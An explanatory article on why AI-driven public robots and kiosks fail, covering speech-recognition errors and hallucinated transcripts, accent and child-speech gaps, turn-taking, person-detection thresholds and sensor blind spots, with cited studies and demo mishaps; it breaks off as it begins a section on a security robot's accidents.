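# Why AI systems in public-facing robots and kiosks fail in unexpected ways, and how to test them before launch

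## What these systems are and what counts as a failure

A public-facing system is a robot or kiosk that members of the public meet or use without training. Museums use them to greet visitors, shops and restaurants to advise customers or take orders, and stations and conference venues to give directions. Many now run on AI, meaning software that has learned its task from large sets of examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Their replies often come from a language model, a program that has learned from text to generate answers word by word.

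These machines go wrong in ways that are hard to trace. *Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!* (Axelsson, Reimann et al., 2025) contains six short first-hand accounts of robots misbehaving. In one, a researcher was at a university to speak on a panel about AI, and another panellist had brought a robot from a local technology museum to demonstrate language models in robots. During the preparations, the researcher greeted the robot and asked what it could do. It replied, "I love you, too". The room was noisy and full of movement, so the researcher had expected silence, or perhaps a request to repeat the question.

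### The chain of parts

A chain of parts connected the greeting to that reply. The first part is the sensors, such as microphones, cameras, distance sensors and touchscreens. Interpretation software then turns their signals into usable information. For example, a speech recogniser converts recorded sound into text, and other software locates a person in a camera image. Another part chooses the reply or action using a fixed script, a menu or a language model, and loudspeakers, screens, wheels and arms carry it out. The last part is recovery, which gets the exchange back on course after a mistake, for example by asking the visitor to repeat something, offering buttons in place of speech, stopping the motors or calling a member of staff. The system at the panel never asked for the question to be repeated, which would have been the simplest form of recovery.

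Nobody has established which part went wrong. Axelsson and colleagues infer the mishearing from the reply alone, and give no robot model, noise level, log or transcript. One guess, based on the word "too", is that the speech recogniser had turned the greeting into a declaration of love, in which case the language model responded sensibly to its input. But the recogniser may equally have passed on a few broken fragments that the model filled out, or the microphone may have picked up somebody else's remark. Each of these faults would need a different repair.

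The developers of a receptionist robot for hospital waiting rooms did keep the recogniser's output. *Working with Troubles and Failures in Conversation Between Humans and Robots* (Förster et al., 2023) reprints part of a session from a laboratory evaluation with students. A user asked for help finding the exit. The recogniser picked up only the word "please", and the robot made small talk about the size of the building, adding that people could ask it for help if they ever got lost. When the user tried again, the recogniser transcribed "exit" as "Netflix", and the robot remarked on all the waiting around. The user said thank you and left. These replies would look about as arbitrary to a bystander as the one at the panel, but the recogniser's text makes it easy to see that the failure was in speech recognition.

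### Social robots, service robots, kiosks and demonstrators

How much of the chain a machine has depends on its type. A social robot has a body and is built to interact with people through speech, gesture and gaze, so it has all the parts, and a failure in any of them can spoil the exchange. Pepper, a commercial humanoid with a tablet on its chest, is a common example. Researchers sometimes have a hidden person do part of the robot's work, which they call a Wizard of Oz test. Axelsson and colleagues describe a robot, built for trials on public transport, that relied on a human operator to type its answers to unexpected questions. The team tried a language model in the operator's place but gave up on it when it invented answers.

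A service robot does a practical job, such as delivering parcels or collecting rubbish. (Social robots usually count as service robots too.) It mainly uses input from cameras and distance sensors to control its wheels. It may speak only a few recorded phrases, and many of the people around it never chose to deal with it. When something goes wrong, it often stops and waits for someone to clear the way.

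A kiosk has a touchscreen, sometimes with a microphone and a camera, and it answers through a screen or loudspeaker. It does not move, so it cannot strike anyone, but the way it interprets input and chooses replies can be as complex as a robot's. A visitor who gets a wrong answer from a kiosk is also no better able to check it than one who gets a wrong answer from a robot. The kiosk's one advantage in recovering from errors is its screen, which can show a list of choices when speech fails.

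A demonstrator is a system that its makers show to an audience to display what it can do. The term describes a use and a stage of development, so a machine of any build can be one. A demonstrator is usually less mature than a product. It has the parts that produce the impressive behaviour, but it may depend on engineers standing next to it to recover when something goes wrong. The museum robot became a demonstrator for an afternoon when its programmer took it from its usual workplace to the panel.

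### What counts as a failure

A failure is behaviour that departs from what the builders intended or from what the setting requires, whether or not a component broke. The setting's requirements matter a good deal in public. Axelsson and colleagues placed a robot in the wine aisle of a supermarket to recommend wines by price, type and ingredients, and it did. But when a customer asked where the recommended bottle was, the robot could name only the general category, which left two shelves to search. The customer voiced annoyance, ignored the recommendation and picked a wine without the robot's help. The robot had done everything its builders designed it to do, but customers reasonably expect a machine that stands in for a shop assistant to point to the wine it recommends, as an assistant could.

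Under narrower definitions, the wine robot would not have failed. *Human-in-the-loop error detection in an object organization task with a social robot* (2024) collects several from the robotics literature, including the inability of a robot or its equipment "to function normally". The most widely used definition comes from Daniel Brooks's doctoral thesis, which describes a failure as "a degraded state of ability" that makes behaviour deviate from the ideal, normal or correct. Honig and Oron-Gilad (2018) adopt this definition in *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* and interpret it broadly to include behaviour that only seems wrong to the person watching. Even so, "degraded" does not describe the wine robot well, because its abilities had not changed since the first day.

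Honig and Oron-Gilad also distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault, such as poor lighting, can cause an error, which is a faulty state of the system, such as software not recognising a face. An error can then lead to a failure in the system's behaviour, such as a robot ignoring the person in front of it. A fault does not always lead to a failure, so a machine can run for weeks with a defect that nobody has noticed.

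One review of 52 studies sorts failures into technical and interaction failures. Technical failures come from hardware or software. Software failures include design mistakes, problems passing data between modules (data that are missing, wrong, late or duplicated) and processing problems, such as a crash or a condition that never triggers. Interaction failures arise from uncertainties in dealing with the surroundings, other machines and people. They include breaches of social norms and human errors, such as pressing the wrong button (a slip), forgetting to switch the robot off (a lapse) or deliberately steering it into a wall.

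Real cases can fit more than one of these categories. The reply at the panel may have been a technical failure, if the recogniser passed wrong text to the language model. It was also an interaction failure on two counts, because noise in the room probably contributed and the reply broke a social norm. The categories overlap because some failures are sorted by cause and others by effect. For someone running a public-facing system, the effect is the more practical guide. By that measure, an interaction failure is any failure in the exchange with a person, such as interrupting, answering the wrong question or breaking a norm, whatever the cause.

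The review's proposal to rate every failure twice, once for its severity to the robot's functioning and once for its severity to people's future acceptance of the robot, is probably more useful than the two categories. The panel robot kept working, so its failure barely registers on the first scale. It rates worse on the second, because the researcher laughed off the robot's words at the time but later reflected that they could have counted as harassment if the programmer standing alongside had said them. Research has focused heavily on the first scale. Almost all the errors in the 52 studies were technical, a handful of studies looked at breaches of social norms, and none focused on human error. That count dates from 2018, before language models greatly expanded what robots could say.

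Visitors don't see these categories and have to infer the cause of a failure from what the robot visibly does, as Stedtler and colleagues (2026) note in *Helping or watching it happen*. Rudaz and Licoppe (2025), in *Should robots display what they hear?*, question whether researchers should decide in advance what counts as an error. They filmed people with a Pepper robot at the Cité des Sciences et de l'Industrie, a large science museum in Paris, while the robot's tablet showed the text its speech recogniser had produced. Some visitors treated a reply or a handshake as fitting until they read the tablet and found that the robot had misheard them. Only then did they treat the same act as a mistake. The close analysis rests on two video fragments from a collection of about 200 interactions, so it shows that this happens but not how often. When the reply happens to suit, a recogniser can fail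 without any visible sign, and a tester who watches only the visitors will miss the failure. Reading only the logs would miss failures like the wine robot's.

### Why a public place differs from a laboratory

In a laboratory study, researchers choose the participants, tell them what to do and keep an experimenter in the room. They try to control the variables so that the storyline and its outcome are predictable (Giuliani, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Errors and mistakes in human-robot interactions*). A machine in a station hall is used by whoever walks up, including small children, people with strong accents or poor hearing, and groups who talk to one another and to the machine at the same time. These users have had no instructions or practice, and they have no experimenter to suggest speaking louder or to restart a program that has hung. This last difference is easy to underrate, because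 an experimenter who helps in such small ways is fixing problems the system would otherwise have to recover from itself.

Encounters are also short. *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (Liang, Babel and colleagues, 2026) draws on 42 years of combined experience with robots outside the laboratory. It describes passers-by, rarely found in laboratories, who share a space with a robot without intending to interact with it. A robot that stops abruptly may startle them because they have had no time to learn how it behaves. Physical conditions also vary. A location can be too dark for the sensors or too bright for anyone to read the screen, and a robot that depends on spoken answers is useless at a noisy festival.

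A deployment by a member of that team, in the rotunda of a university building, shows how the setting can affect a robot indirectly. More people came than the team expected, so the robot moved more than it had in any test, and after several hours one of its motors overheated and had to cool before a restart. In the terms of the 2018 review, this was a hardware failure, although it originated in the size of the crowd. Rain also changed conditions at the site, because people who would normally have walked straight through stood inside until it stopped.

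These examples share a mismatch between the data and conditions engineers used to build and test a system and those it later encounters. Machine-learning researchers call this distribution shift. A learned component does well on inputs that resemble its training examples, and its test score measures its performance on the mix of inputs in the test. As an invented example, suppose a speech recogniser gets 5% of words wrong in a quiet room and 40% in a crowd. If 95% of the test recordings are quiet, its word error rate is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 40%, or just under 7%. In a hall where four-fifths of the speech is spoken over crowd noise, the rate is 33%. The rate rises because the mix of inputs has changed, even though no part of the recogniser has broken.

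That failure is relatively benign, because the engineers could have predicted it from figures they already had. It is worse when the test contained no examples of a condition at all. Axelsson and colleagues describe a patient-interviewing robot that a developer was preparing for the opening of a laboratory. Parts of it had passed tests with generic answers. The robot opened every conversation by asking for a name, but when colleagues from several countries tried it, it could not recognise their names, however carefully they pronounced them. A different set of testers was enough to reveal the problem before the opening.

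Builders can make such gaps visible by writing down the system's operating conditions, meaning the limits of place, crowd, noise, light, users and tasks within which it should work. Without this record, when the system performs badly, nobody can tell whether it failed within those limits or was being used outside them.

### How good the evidence is

Most publicly known failures come from video, which doesn't show the cause. At the Computex 2026 trade fair in Taiwan, a Neura Robotics humanoid running on Qualcomm hardware collapsed next to a Qualcomm executive during his talk. TechSpot's *Qualcomm's humanoid robot demo went hilariously wrong* (2026) describes the robot folding backwards, while NDTV's *AI Humanoid Robot Collapses In Taiwan During Live Demo, Video Viral* (2026) describes it falling face-first. Qualcomm's statement, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm-powered robot collapses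 spectacularly on stage during company's keynote*, says the robot lowered itself to its knees in a designed "safe-collapse" after a brief communication glitch, and that "the safety systems worked as intended".

There are three descriptions of the fall but only one explanation, and it comes from a company that sells the hardware. That explanation may be correct, since a controlled shutdown is a sensible response to a lost signal, and Qualcomm and Neura are best placed to know what happened. But even if its safety functions worked, the robot failed, because it was there to stand beside a speaker and staff ended up carrying it off under a cloth.

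Less is known about why other demonstration robots failed. When the Russian humanoid AIdol fell on stage in November 2025, the head of the company that made it blamed calibration. Unitree's H2-X lost part of a leg after a failed side flip in Hangzhou in October 2026, one day after its unveiling. Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) relied on footage circulating online, and the company did not reply to the newspaper. Mint's *When humanoid robot fell during Kung Fu China demo* (2026) lists that fall with others from the same year, including a dancing robot in Shenzhen that stumbled, regained its balance and then fell in the same spot, but gives no established cause for any of them.

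Researchers also publish few failures, though they have less to sell. Liang and colleagues say that academic publishing gives little reward for negative results, and that minor problems "occur in every deployment but don't always make it to a final report". Demonstrations are documented less well than studies because, according to Axelsson and colleagues, the team cannot control the surroundings, often records nothing, and has no consent from the people involved. In *What Could Go Wrong*, Jacobs, Ligthart and colleagues (2018) invited other researchers to a workshop to share studies with social robots that had not turned out as expected. In *Failing forward*, Tian, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2026) were still asking for the stories that rarely reach a conference session.

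Public databases of AI incidents don't fully solve this problem, because many incidents never reach them. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the process as a funnel: someone must notice the harm, recognise it as a failure of AI and report it, and then the report must reach the database and fall within its scope. The losses compound at each stage. A shocking chatbot output that goes viral is likely to be recorded, as is a fatal crash that a regulator investigates, but a visitor whom a kiosk sends to the wrong platform will most likely blame the station, or nobody. The numbers in these databases also need careful interpretation. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, cautions that its sources are mostly in English and favour sudden, alarming events, and that one product can generate many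 entries.

Incident reports like these can't give a failure rate for public-facing systems. The number of reported failures is the number of encounters multiplied by the share that failed and the share of those failures that somebody reported, and we know only the total. Comparisons between kinds of failure are also unreliable, because nearly all collapses of humanoids during keynotes must get reported, and almost no cases of a kiosk misunderstanding a question. To calculate a rate, someone has to log running time as well as breakdowns. Honig and Oron-Gilad note that where engineers have done this for robots in the field, the mean time between failures was often no more than a few hours.

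## How speech recognition and turn-taking fail in public places

A public-facing system that takes spoken requests has to turn sound into text before it can choose a reply. Its microphone picks up everything in range, so software has to detect speech, separate the visitor's voice from other sounds, convert it into words and judge when the visitor has finished speaking. One program often does several of these jobs at once, which makes it hard to trace a mistake to a particular step. The language model then receives plain text, with nothing to mark a wrong sentence as wrong.

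### How engineers count recognition errors

Word error rate is the usual measure of a speech recogniser. Engineers line up the recogniser's text with a correct transcript and count the substituted words (S), the deleted words (D) and the inserted words (I). They divide the total by N, the number of words the person actually spoke:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Word error rate gives every word the same weight, so a transcript with a lower rate can be worse for the customer. Suppose a customer says "Two coffees no milk please". If the recogniser outputs "two coffees and milk please", one of the five words is wrong and the rate is 20%, but the customer gets milk. If it outputs "too coffees no milk pleas", two words are wrong and the rate is 40%, but a barista reading the ticket would still make the right drinks.

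An average error rate also doesn't show how the errors are spread. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, point out that a rate of 9% on a message of eleven similar sentences could mean one wrong word in every eleven, or one whole sentence missing from an otherwise correct text. At a kiosk, the second pattern might mean that ten customers get what they asked for and the eleventh gets no response. The measure is also erratic on very short answers. If a visitor says "yes" and the system outputs "yes thank you", the two extra words against one spoken word give an error rate of 200%.

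Scores from different studies are only roughly comparable, because researchers prepare the text differently. Most tests convert numbers to a common form before scoring. Mansoor and colleagues instead counted "seven" in place of "7" as an error, because they were studying dictation, where the user sees the text. When they rescored their quiet recordings with a standard clean-up program, every recogniser's error rate fell, by 1.0 to 3.8 percentage points.

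### Distance, crowds and the machine's own voice

A visitor may stand a metre or two from a kiosk's microphone. In open space, sound drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so a visitor who steps back from half a metre to two metres sounds about 12 decibels quieter to the microphone, while the crowd noise stays the same. Indoors, the walls and floor also reflect the voice, and the reflections overlap with the words that follow.

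Mansoor and colleagues tested eleven recognisers in October and early November 2026, including services from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Zoom. All of them transcribe speech as it arrives, as a robot or kiosk needs to. On messages read aloud in a quiet room, most had word error rates between about 4% and 10%. The team also tested them on a public collection of audiobook sentences that researchers had played in a room and recorded with a distant microphone. When several other people were talking in the background in those recordings, error rates ranged from 38.7% to 94.9%, mostly because the recognisers left out words.

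The comparison is rough because one team member read all the quiet messages and the team scored the two sets differently. A person in a crowd might also speak louder or lean towards the microphone, unlike a loudspeaker playing an audiobook. But the gap is too large for these differences to explain most of it.

The distant recordings also changed which recogniser looked best. Zoom's had the lowest error rate with background talk, but it was worse than average with a distant microphone in a quiet room. Google's Gemini returned no text within 30 seconds for 67 of the 100 recordings with background talk, and its error rate on the other 33 was 40.3%. Both failures raise the word error rate, although a visitor would find the machine unresponsive in the first case and might get an answer to the wrong question in the second.

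A second speaker is harder to deal with than a fan or an escalator, because the unwanted sound is also speech. The recogniser may perfectly transcribe a bystander's remark, which is useless for working out what the visitor asked.

The microphone also picks up the machine's own speech, and the loudspeaker is usually much closer to it than the visitor is. Unless the software removes or ignores that sound, the system may respond to its own speech. The simplest precaution is to turn off speech recognition while the machine is talking, but the system then misses anything the visitor says during that time, including a correction.

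### Deciding whether anyone is speaking

Many systems put a voice activity detector in front of the recogniser. This small program decides whether a stretch of audio contains speech, and it can discard the rest. A strict setting keeps out coughs and clattering trays, but it can also discard people's speech.

Mansoor and colleagues measured this loss by testing Whisper, a free recogniser from OpenAI, on whispered speech. On 16 whispered messages, its word error rate was 10.1% when it received all the audio and 51.4% when a detector first removed apparent silence. On recordings of 107 people whispering the same passage, the detector raised the rate from 11.5% to 42.9%. A second recogniser, Qwen, left out 32.2% of the words in the 16 messages. When the team made its detector less strict, that fell to 5.7%, with no increase in the error rate on ordinary speech.

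Few people whisper to a kiosk, and a whisper lacks the vocal-cord vibration that even a very quiet voice has. The figures therefore can't be used to estimate how many of a shy child's words a kiosk would miss. They do show that a default setting outside the recogniser can make the system miss more words than the recogniser gets wrong.

In a crowd, the detector makes the opposite error and lets through speech that isn't meant for the machine. Its job is to find speech, so a remark from the next person in the queue or a station announcement gets through as easily as the visitor's own request.

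### Text from noise and silence

Some recognisers turn sound that contains no speech into complete, grammatical sentences, which researchers call hallucinations. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) explains that the correct transcript of such audio is empty, so any text is an error. Word error rate cannot measure these errors because it divides by the number of words in the correct transcript, which is zero.

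These errors occur because the part of the recogniser that produces text is itself a language model. In Whisper, an encoder converts sound into numbers, and a decoder uses the numbers to produce text piece by piece. The decoder has also learned which words tend to follow which. Clear speech determines which words it chooses, but when the sound is weak or contains no speech, the decoder relies on these learned patterns and still produces fluent text, as Zolkepli (2026) explains in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*. Whisper has no word for silence, so it can only stop producing text, which it does badly.

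Whisper often produces words from audio that contains no speech, though the reported rates vary widely. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Barański, Jasiński and colleagues found that Whisper large-v3 produced words for 40.3% of 301,317 clips of everyday sounds, artificial noise and silence. Zolkepli found that the same version did so for 61.9% of 42 clips of room tone, 97.0% of 600 music clips and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) reports a rate of 92.0% on WHAM!, a collection of background noise recorded largely in cafés, bars and restaurants, and 66.9% for a smaller Whisper model on the same noise.

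Part of the variation comes from what researchers count as output. If a lone full stop counts, Zolkepli's figures for large-v3 all become 100%. Clip length also matters. When Barański's team cut or joined 200 sound files to set lengths, Whisper produced text for 52.1% of them at one second, 11.6% at ten seconds and 62.3% at thirty. The one-second result is the most worrying for a kiosk, because a cough or a dropped tray that wrongly triggers the speech detector will probably reach the recogniser as a very short clip. None of these percentages is a rate per visitor, which depends on how often sound without speech reaches the recogniser.

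The same invented phrases recur. In the 2025 study, "thank you" made up about a quarter of the hallucinations and "thanks for watching" another tenth. Subtitle credits also appeared, which suggests that Whisper learned these phrases from video transcripts. A robot does little harm by saying "You're welcome" to an empty room, but the list also included a threat with obscenities, and a language model might reply with a threat or obscenities of its own. The "I love you, too" at the university panel could have been a reply to an invented phrase, but without the recogniser's output that is only a guess.

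Recognisers other than Whisper also invent text. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had people check the output of seven recognisers, four versions of Whisper and three from Nvidia, on 3,611 clips from companies' calls with investors. Each recogniser invented text on between 21.4% and 43.8% of the clips. The team picked clips on which the recognisers disagreed, so these are not rates to expect in use. They also left out clips in which several people spoke at once, which is common in a public hall. Invented text appeared even in transcripts with a word error rate as low as 6.25%, so a low error rate does not rule it out.

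All seven of the recognisers at some point transcribed "okay" and "yeah" when nobody had said them. Customers use these words to confirm an order, so a kiosk that asks "Is that everything?" and then picks up a second of clatter could treat the noise as confirmation.

Some newer systems skip the separate recogniser and feed sound straight into a language model, but they can still invent text. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) tested two such models and found that they rarely invented text on recordings of parliamentary speeches, but did so at rates of up to 20% on noisier telephone calls.

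#### What reduces the inventions

A voice activity detector greatly reduces transcription errors caused by noise. Barański's team took 80 recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added noises before and after the speech. The word error rate rose to 104.8%, because the recogniser produced more wrong words than the speakers had said. Running a good detector before the recogniser cut the rate to 8.0%. Deleting repeated text and known invented phrases from the transcripts instead cut it to 17.1%, and combining the two methods cut it to 6.5%. However, the list of invented phrases leaves out "thank you", the most common invention, because visitors really do say it.

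Silero, the detector that rescued these recordings, also missed the whispered messages. An operator therefore has to choose between a system that answers noise and one that ignores quiet people, and the right setting depends on the hall.

Retraining the recogniser involves a similar trade-off. Zolkepli tested a Malaysian version of Whisper whose developers had added recordings without speech to its training data. It produced words on only 16.7% of the room-tone clips, but it had become less likely to output any text and recovered just 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for the original. Zolkepli then trained versions on both noise that should give no text and recordings of the same stock phrases being spoken. The best version produced words on 2.4% of the room-tone clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. This is a large improvement, but the phrases were computer-generated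 speech and Zolkepli was testing his own remedy. The same version still produced words on 47.8% of real recordings without voices.

Detecting invented text after transcription is harder. The best detector tested on Whisper in *HALAS* found 58.5% of the transcripts that contained it, and nearly half of its alarms were false.

Testing with ordinary recordings reveals little of this. Zolkepli searched several collections for clips that made a recogniser fail in this way. Such clips made up 0.41% of those from GigaSpeech, which draws on podcasts and YouTube but contains only the parts where someone is talking. They made up 54.70% of those from AudioSet, which consists of unedited sound from YouTube and is much closer to what a kiosk's microphone picks up.

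### Accents, languages and names

Error rates also depend on who is speaking. In the best-known test, from 2020, Koenecke and colleagues measured five commercial recognisers. *TRIDENT* (2025), a paper on emergency calls in Caribbean English, reports that the average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers.

Despite larger models and more training data, newer speech recognisers have mostly not narrowed the gap in error rates between accents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) compared 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025, using eight sets of recordings. For each set, they measured the gap between a standard American or British accent and the accent with the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26, for Vietnamese English. It narrowed over time in only two of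 the eight sets, and in one of those it widened again with the latest releases.

Choosing the accent with the worst results in each set makes the gap look larger than it would be for a typical non-standard speaker, but it is reasonable for a machine that has to serve everyone. Many of the recordings were of people reading prepared sentences, which are easier to recognize than requests made in a queue.

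A newer recogniser can also be much worse for some people, so each software update to a kiosk carries this risk. On one set of short sentences, Meta's MMS model had an error rate 65 points higher than an earlier version of Whisper for speakers of English influenced by Nkore, a Ugandan language. The changes for mainstream American speech were far smaller. Metzger and colleagues think the reason is what developers test. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in these models' technical reports considered accent diversity, so a model could get worse for these speakers without anyone noticing.

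Speech recognisers can make the most mistakes on the words a kiosk most needs to get right. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) found average error rates as low as 12% to 18% for Kenyan and Ugandan English, but most recognisers got more than 40% of the words wrong in tests of African names, numbers and spoken financial commands.

The patient-interviewing robot that could not recognise its users' names either turned them into other words or asked users to repeat them. At first the developer and colleagues laughed and treated it as a challenge, but they became frustrated once they realised they could not use their real names. Axelsson and colleagues note that the fault is more serious if the robot is collecting data than if it is only chatting, because an interview could be filed under the wrong name.

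An overall accuracy score can hide a speech recogniser's trouble with names. In the English dictation tests by Mansoor and colleagues, Deepgram's Nova-3 got 81.4% of name words right, compared with 91.1% of other words. Names were so rare in the test that this gap added only about 0.2 points to its word error rate. The team did not use Deepgram's option to supply special vocabulary in advance. A museum could use it for the names of its exhibits and artists, but no list will contain every visitor's name.

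Speech recognisers can also lose part of what visitors say when they switch languages. The same team joined sentences in English and other languages into single recordings. With only English selected, three recognisers lost the non-English part in 86% to 99% of cases, compared with 33% to 46% when both languages were selected. A tourist who starts a question in English and finishes it in Spanish may get an answer to only the first half, and the transcript may not show that anything is missing. Selecting the right language does not always help. On Emirati Arabic, every recogniser had an error rate of about 49% or more with its default settings, although the dialect has no standard spelling, so some of those errors may only be spelling differences.

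### Children and people with speech impairments

Most speech recognisers are trained mainly on adults, whose voices and sentence structure differ from children's. *KIRA* (2026), a paper on a reading test for children, compared seven recognisers on 3,027 recordings from MyST, a collection of conversations between schoolchildren and a virtual science tutor. The best, Nvidia's Parakeet, had a word error rate of 13.88%, while Whisper large-v3 had 38.12%. Extra training on children's speech reduced Parakeet's rate to 8.84%, so much of the difficulty seems to come from a lack of children's speech in the training data.

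*ChildVox* (2026) gives a very different figure for a large Whisper model on the same collection, 14.80%. Differences in how the two teams selected and prepared the recordings may explain some of the gap. In *Benchmarking Training Paradigms, Dataset Composition, and Model Scaling for Child ASR*, for example, Ying, Shankar and colleagues (2025) followed earlier work in removing MyST recordings on which Whisper got more than half the words wrong. This helps remove bad transcripts, but it also removes recordings of the children whose speech Whisper transcribes least accurately. A low published error rate for children's speech may therefore be a poor guide to how well a kiosk will recognize the children who use it.

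MyST also covers a fairly easy age, 8 to 10, and its speakers are talking to a tutor about school subjects. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) reports error rates for recordings from cameras that younger children wore on their heads at home. The rates were 30% to 37% for adults' speech and 21% to 111% for the children's, and were highest for the youngest children. Larger models are unlikely to solve this on their own. Ying and colleagues found that accuracy on children's speech improved with size up to about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and then levelled off or got worse.

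Accuracy also depends on what the child has to say. After extra training, a small Whisper model in the same study had an error rate of 1.8% on scripted words and sentences from one collection of children's speech, but 11.6% on free answers from that collection. Speech recognition is easier when a kiosk asks a child to choose between "dinosaurs" and "space" than when it asks what the child would like to see.

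The clearest figures on how speech recognition fails people with speech impairments concern invented text. In 2024 Koenecke and colleagues ran more than 13,000 recordings from AphasiaBank through Whisper. Aphasia is a language disorder, often caused by a stroke, that can cause long pauses between words. According to Zolkepli's account, about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of those inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence. The rate was higher for speakers with longer pauses. It was well below the figures for pure noise, but these were recordings of people talking, and those most at risk might also find it hardest to correct the machine.

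### Deciding when the visitor has finished

Long pauses also make it hard to tell when the machine should speak. The simplest end-of-turn detectors wait for a set length of silence. In tests by Mansoor and colleagues, Zoom's recogniser treated 600 milliseconds of silence as the end of a segment until the researchers raised the limit to five seconds.

Neither value would suit every customer. Someone who says "two coffees", looks up at the menu and then adds "no milk please" can pause for longer than 600 milliseconds. By then the system may be confirming two ordinary coffees, and it may miss the rest or treat it as a new request. A five-second limit would let that customer finish, but anyone with a simple order would wait five seconds at a machine that seemed unresponsive. Speech recognition also adds a delay. In the same tests, the final text typically arrived between 313 and 760 milliseconds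 after the audio ended, before any language model had started on a reply.

In a crowd, a system that waits for silence before responding can keep waiting indefinitely if its detector counts background talk as speech. Groups can cause errors even in a quiet room. When a parent says "We'd like two tickets" and turns to ask a child something, the system may mistake the pause for the end of the request and the question to the child for a new request.

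A premature cut-off is hard to find in a transcript because the remaining words often read as a complete sentence. Missing final words are also easy to blame on end-of-turn detection when something else caused them. Two AssemblyAI recognisers dropped the last three or more words from 4 of the 16 whispered messages. When the team switched off end-of-turn detection, 23% to 26% of the whispered words were still missing, so most of the loss must have happened elsewhere in the service.

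Conversations with robots fail often even without a crowd. *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira and colleagues, 2025) describes nearly 16 hours of recordings in which 42 people talked one-to-one with a social robot or a voice assistant that used a language model. Two people who knew how the systems were supposed to behave marked 414 errors, or about one every 2.3 minutes. The errors included interrupting the user, failing to respond and giving a reply that didn't fit what the user had said. The published totals don't separate these types, so it is unclear how many came from turn-taking and how many from misheard words.

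## How robots and kiosks misjudge people and surroundings

Before a robot that greets visitors can listen to them, its sensors and software have to work out whether anyone is there, how far away they are and whether they want to interact. A robot that moves also has to track its own position.

Robots and kiosks detect people and their surroundings mainly with three kinds of sensor. One is an ordinary camera, used with software that has learned from labelled photographs to mark the people in an image. The image contains no distances, so the software may estimate them from people's apparent size, which causes errors with children. A toddler 90 centimetres tall at two metres looks as tall in the image as a 1.8-metre adult at four metres, so software that assumes adult height places the toddler twice as far away as they are.

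A depth camera measures the distance to each point in its view by comparing images from two lenses or by sending out infrared light. A laser scanner calculates distance by sending out pulses of light and timing their reflections. Its measurements are usually accurate to a few centimetres, but simple scanners cover only one horizontal slice of the room, often at shin height.

### Detection thresholds

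Detection software gives each possible person a score, for example between 0 and 1, and developers choose the threshold above which the system reacts. Suppose a team records 1,000 short clips at a kiosk and tries four thresholds on them. Somebody walks up in 200 of the clips. The other 800 show nobody, though some contain a poster of a face, a coat on a chair or a reflection.

| Threshold | People missed (of 200) | False alarms (of 800) |
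|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 120 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 320 |

Lowering the threshold detects more people but also causes more false alarms. The right threshold depends on what the system does after a detection. A kiosk that greets a coat looks silly, but a moving robot that overlooks a person may hit them. A robot can use the thresholds at both ends of the table, slowing down at a score of 0.3 and saying hello only at 0.7.

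The share of reactions that are false alarms also depends on how busy the place is. At a threshold of 0.7, the software in the example reacts 204 times, and 24 of those reactions (12%) are false alarms. On a quiet morning with 20 visitors and still 800 empty clips, the same software would detect about 18 people and raise 24 false alarms, so more than half of its greetings would go to nobody.

As with word error rates, the overall figure can hide how badly the system serves some groups. Suppose 20 of the 200 people were small children, and they accounted for 10 of the 20 misses at 0.7. The overall miss rate is 10%, but the system misses half the children and fewer than 6% of everyone else.

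Developers often reduce false alarms by requiring a high score in several images in a row. At ten images a second, five in a row take half a second, during which a robot moving at one metre per second travels half a metre. The requirement also prevents fewer false alarms than one might expect, because a coat that looks like a person in one image will probably look like one in the next.

### Glass, sunlight and people the sensors miss

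A better threshold cannot help if the sensor never receives a usable signal. Most of a laser pulse passes through clean glass, so the scanner measures the wall behind a glass door and may miss the door itself. A mirror reflects the pulse onto another object, which then appears to stand behind the mirror. Similarly, a visitor's reflection looks like a second visitor to a camera.

Still water and polished floors can deflect a scanner's pulse so that nothing comes back, and black cloth can absorb most of it. A missing reading may therefore mean either that nothing is within range or that the sensor cannot measure what is there. Software that treats every missing reading as free space can send the robot towards a pool. Stairs going down cause a similar problem, because a scanner pointed straight ahead finds no obstacle above the drop. The robot needs a sensor pointed at the floor to detect the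 edge.

Sunlight contains a lot of infrared, which can overwhelm the light a depth camera emits. When the sun is low behind a visitor, an ordinary camera shows them as a dark outline. A robot can therefore pass every test on a cloudy morning and fail in the same entrance hall on a sunny afternoon. In dim light, cameras need longer exposures, which blur anyone who is moving. Laser scanners work well in the dark because they supply their own light.

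Some people are hard to detect in any light. A scanner at shin height may miss an outstretched foot below its beam or the upper body of someone leaning over. Software that looks for two leg-sized curves in the scan can overlook a wheelchair user or someone in a long skirt or mascot costume. Camera software usually learns from pictures in which most people are standing, so it may miss a visitor who crouches to tie a shoelace. In a crowd, people block one another from view, and a child may be visible only as a hand holding an adult's.

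Combining sensors helps because they fail under different conditions. Developers still have to decide what happens when the sensors disagree. If the robot stops whenever any sensor reports a person, it misses fewer people but stops more often for coats and reflections.

### Two accidents with a security robot

The K5, a wheeled patrol robot from the Californian company Knightscope, had two widely reported accidents in 2016 and 2017. Both happened long ago for this technology.

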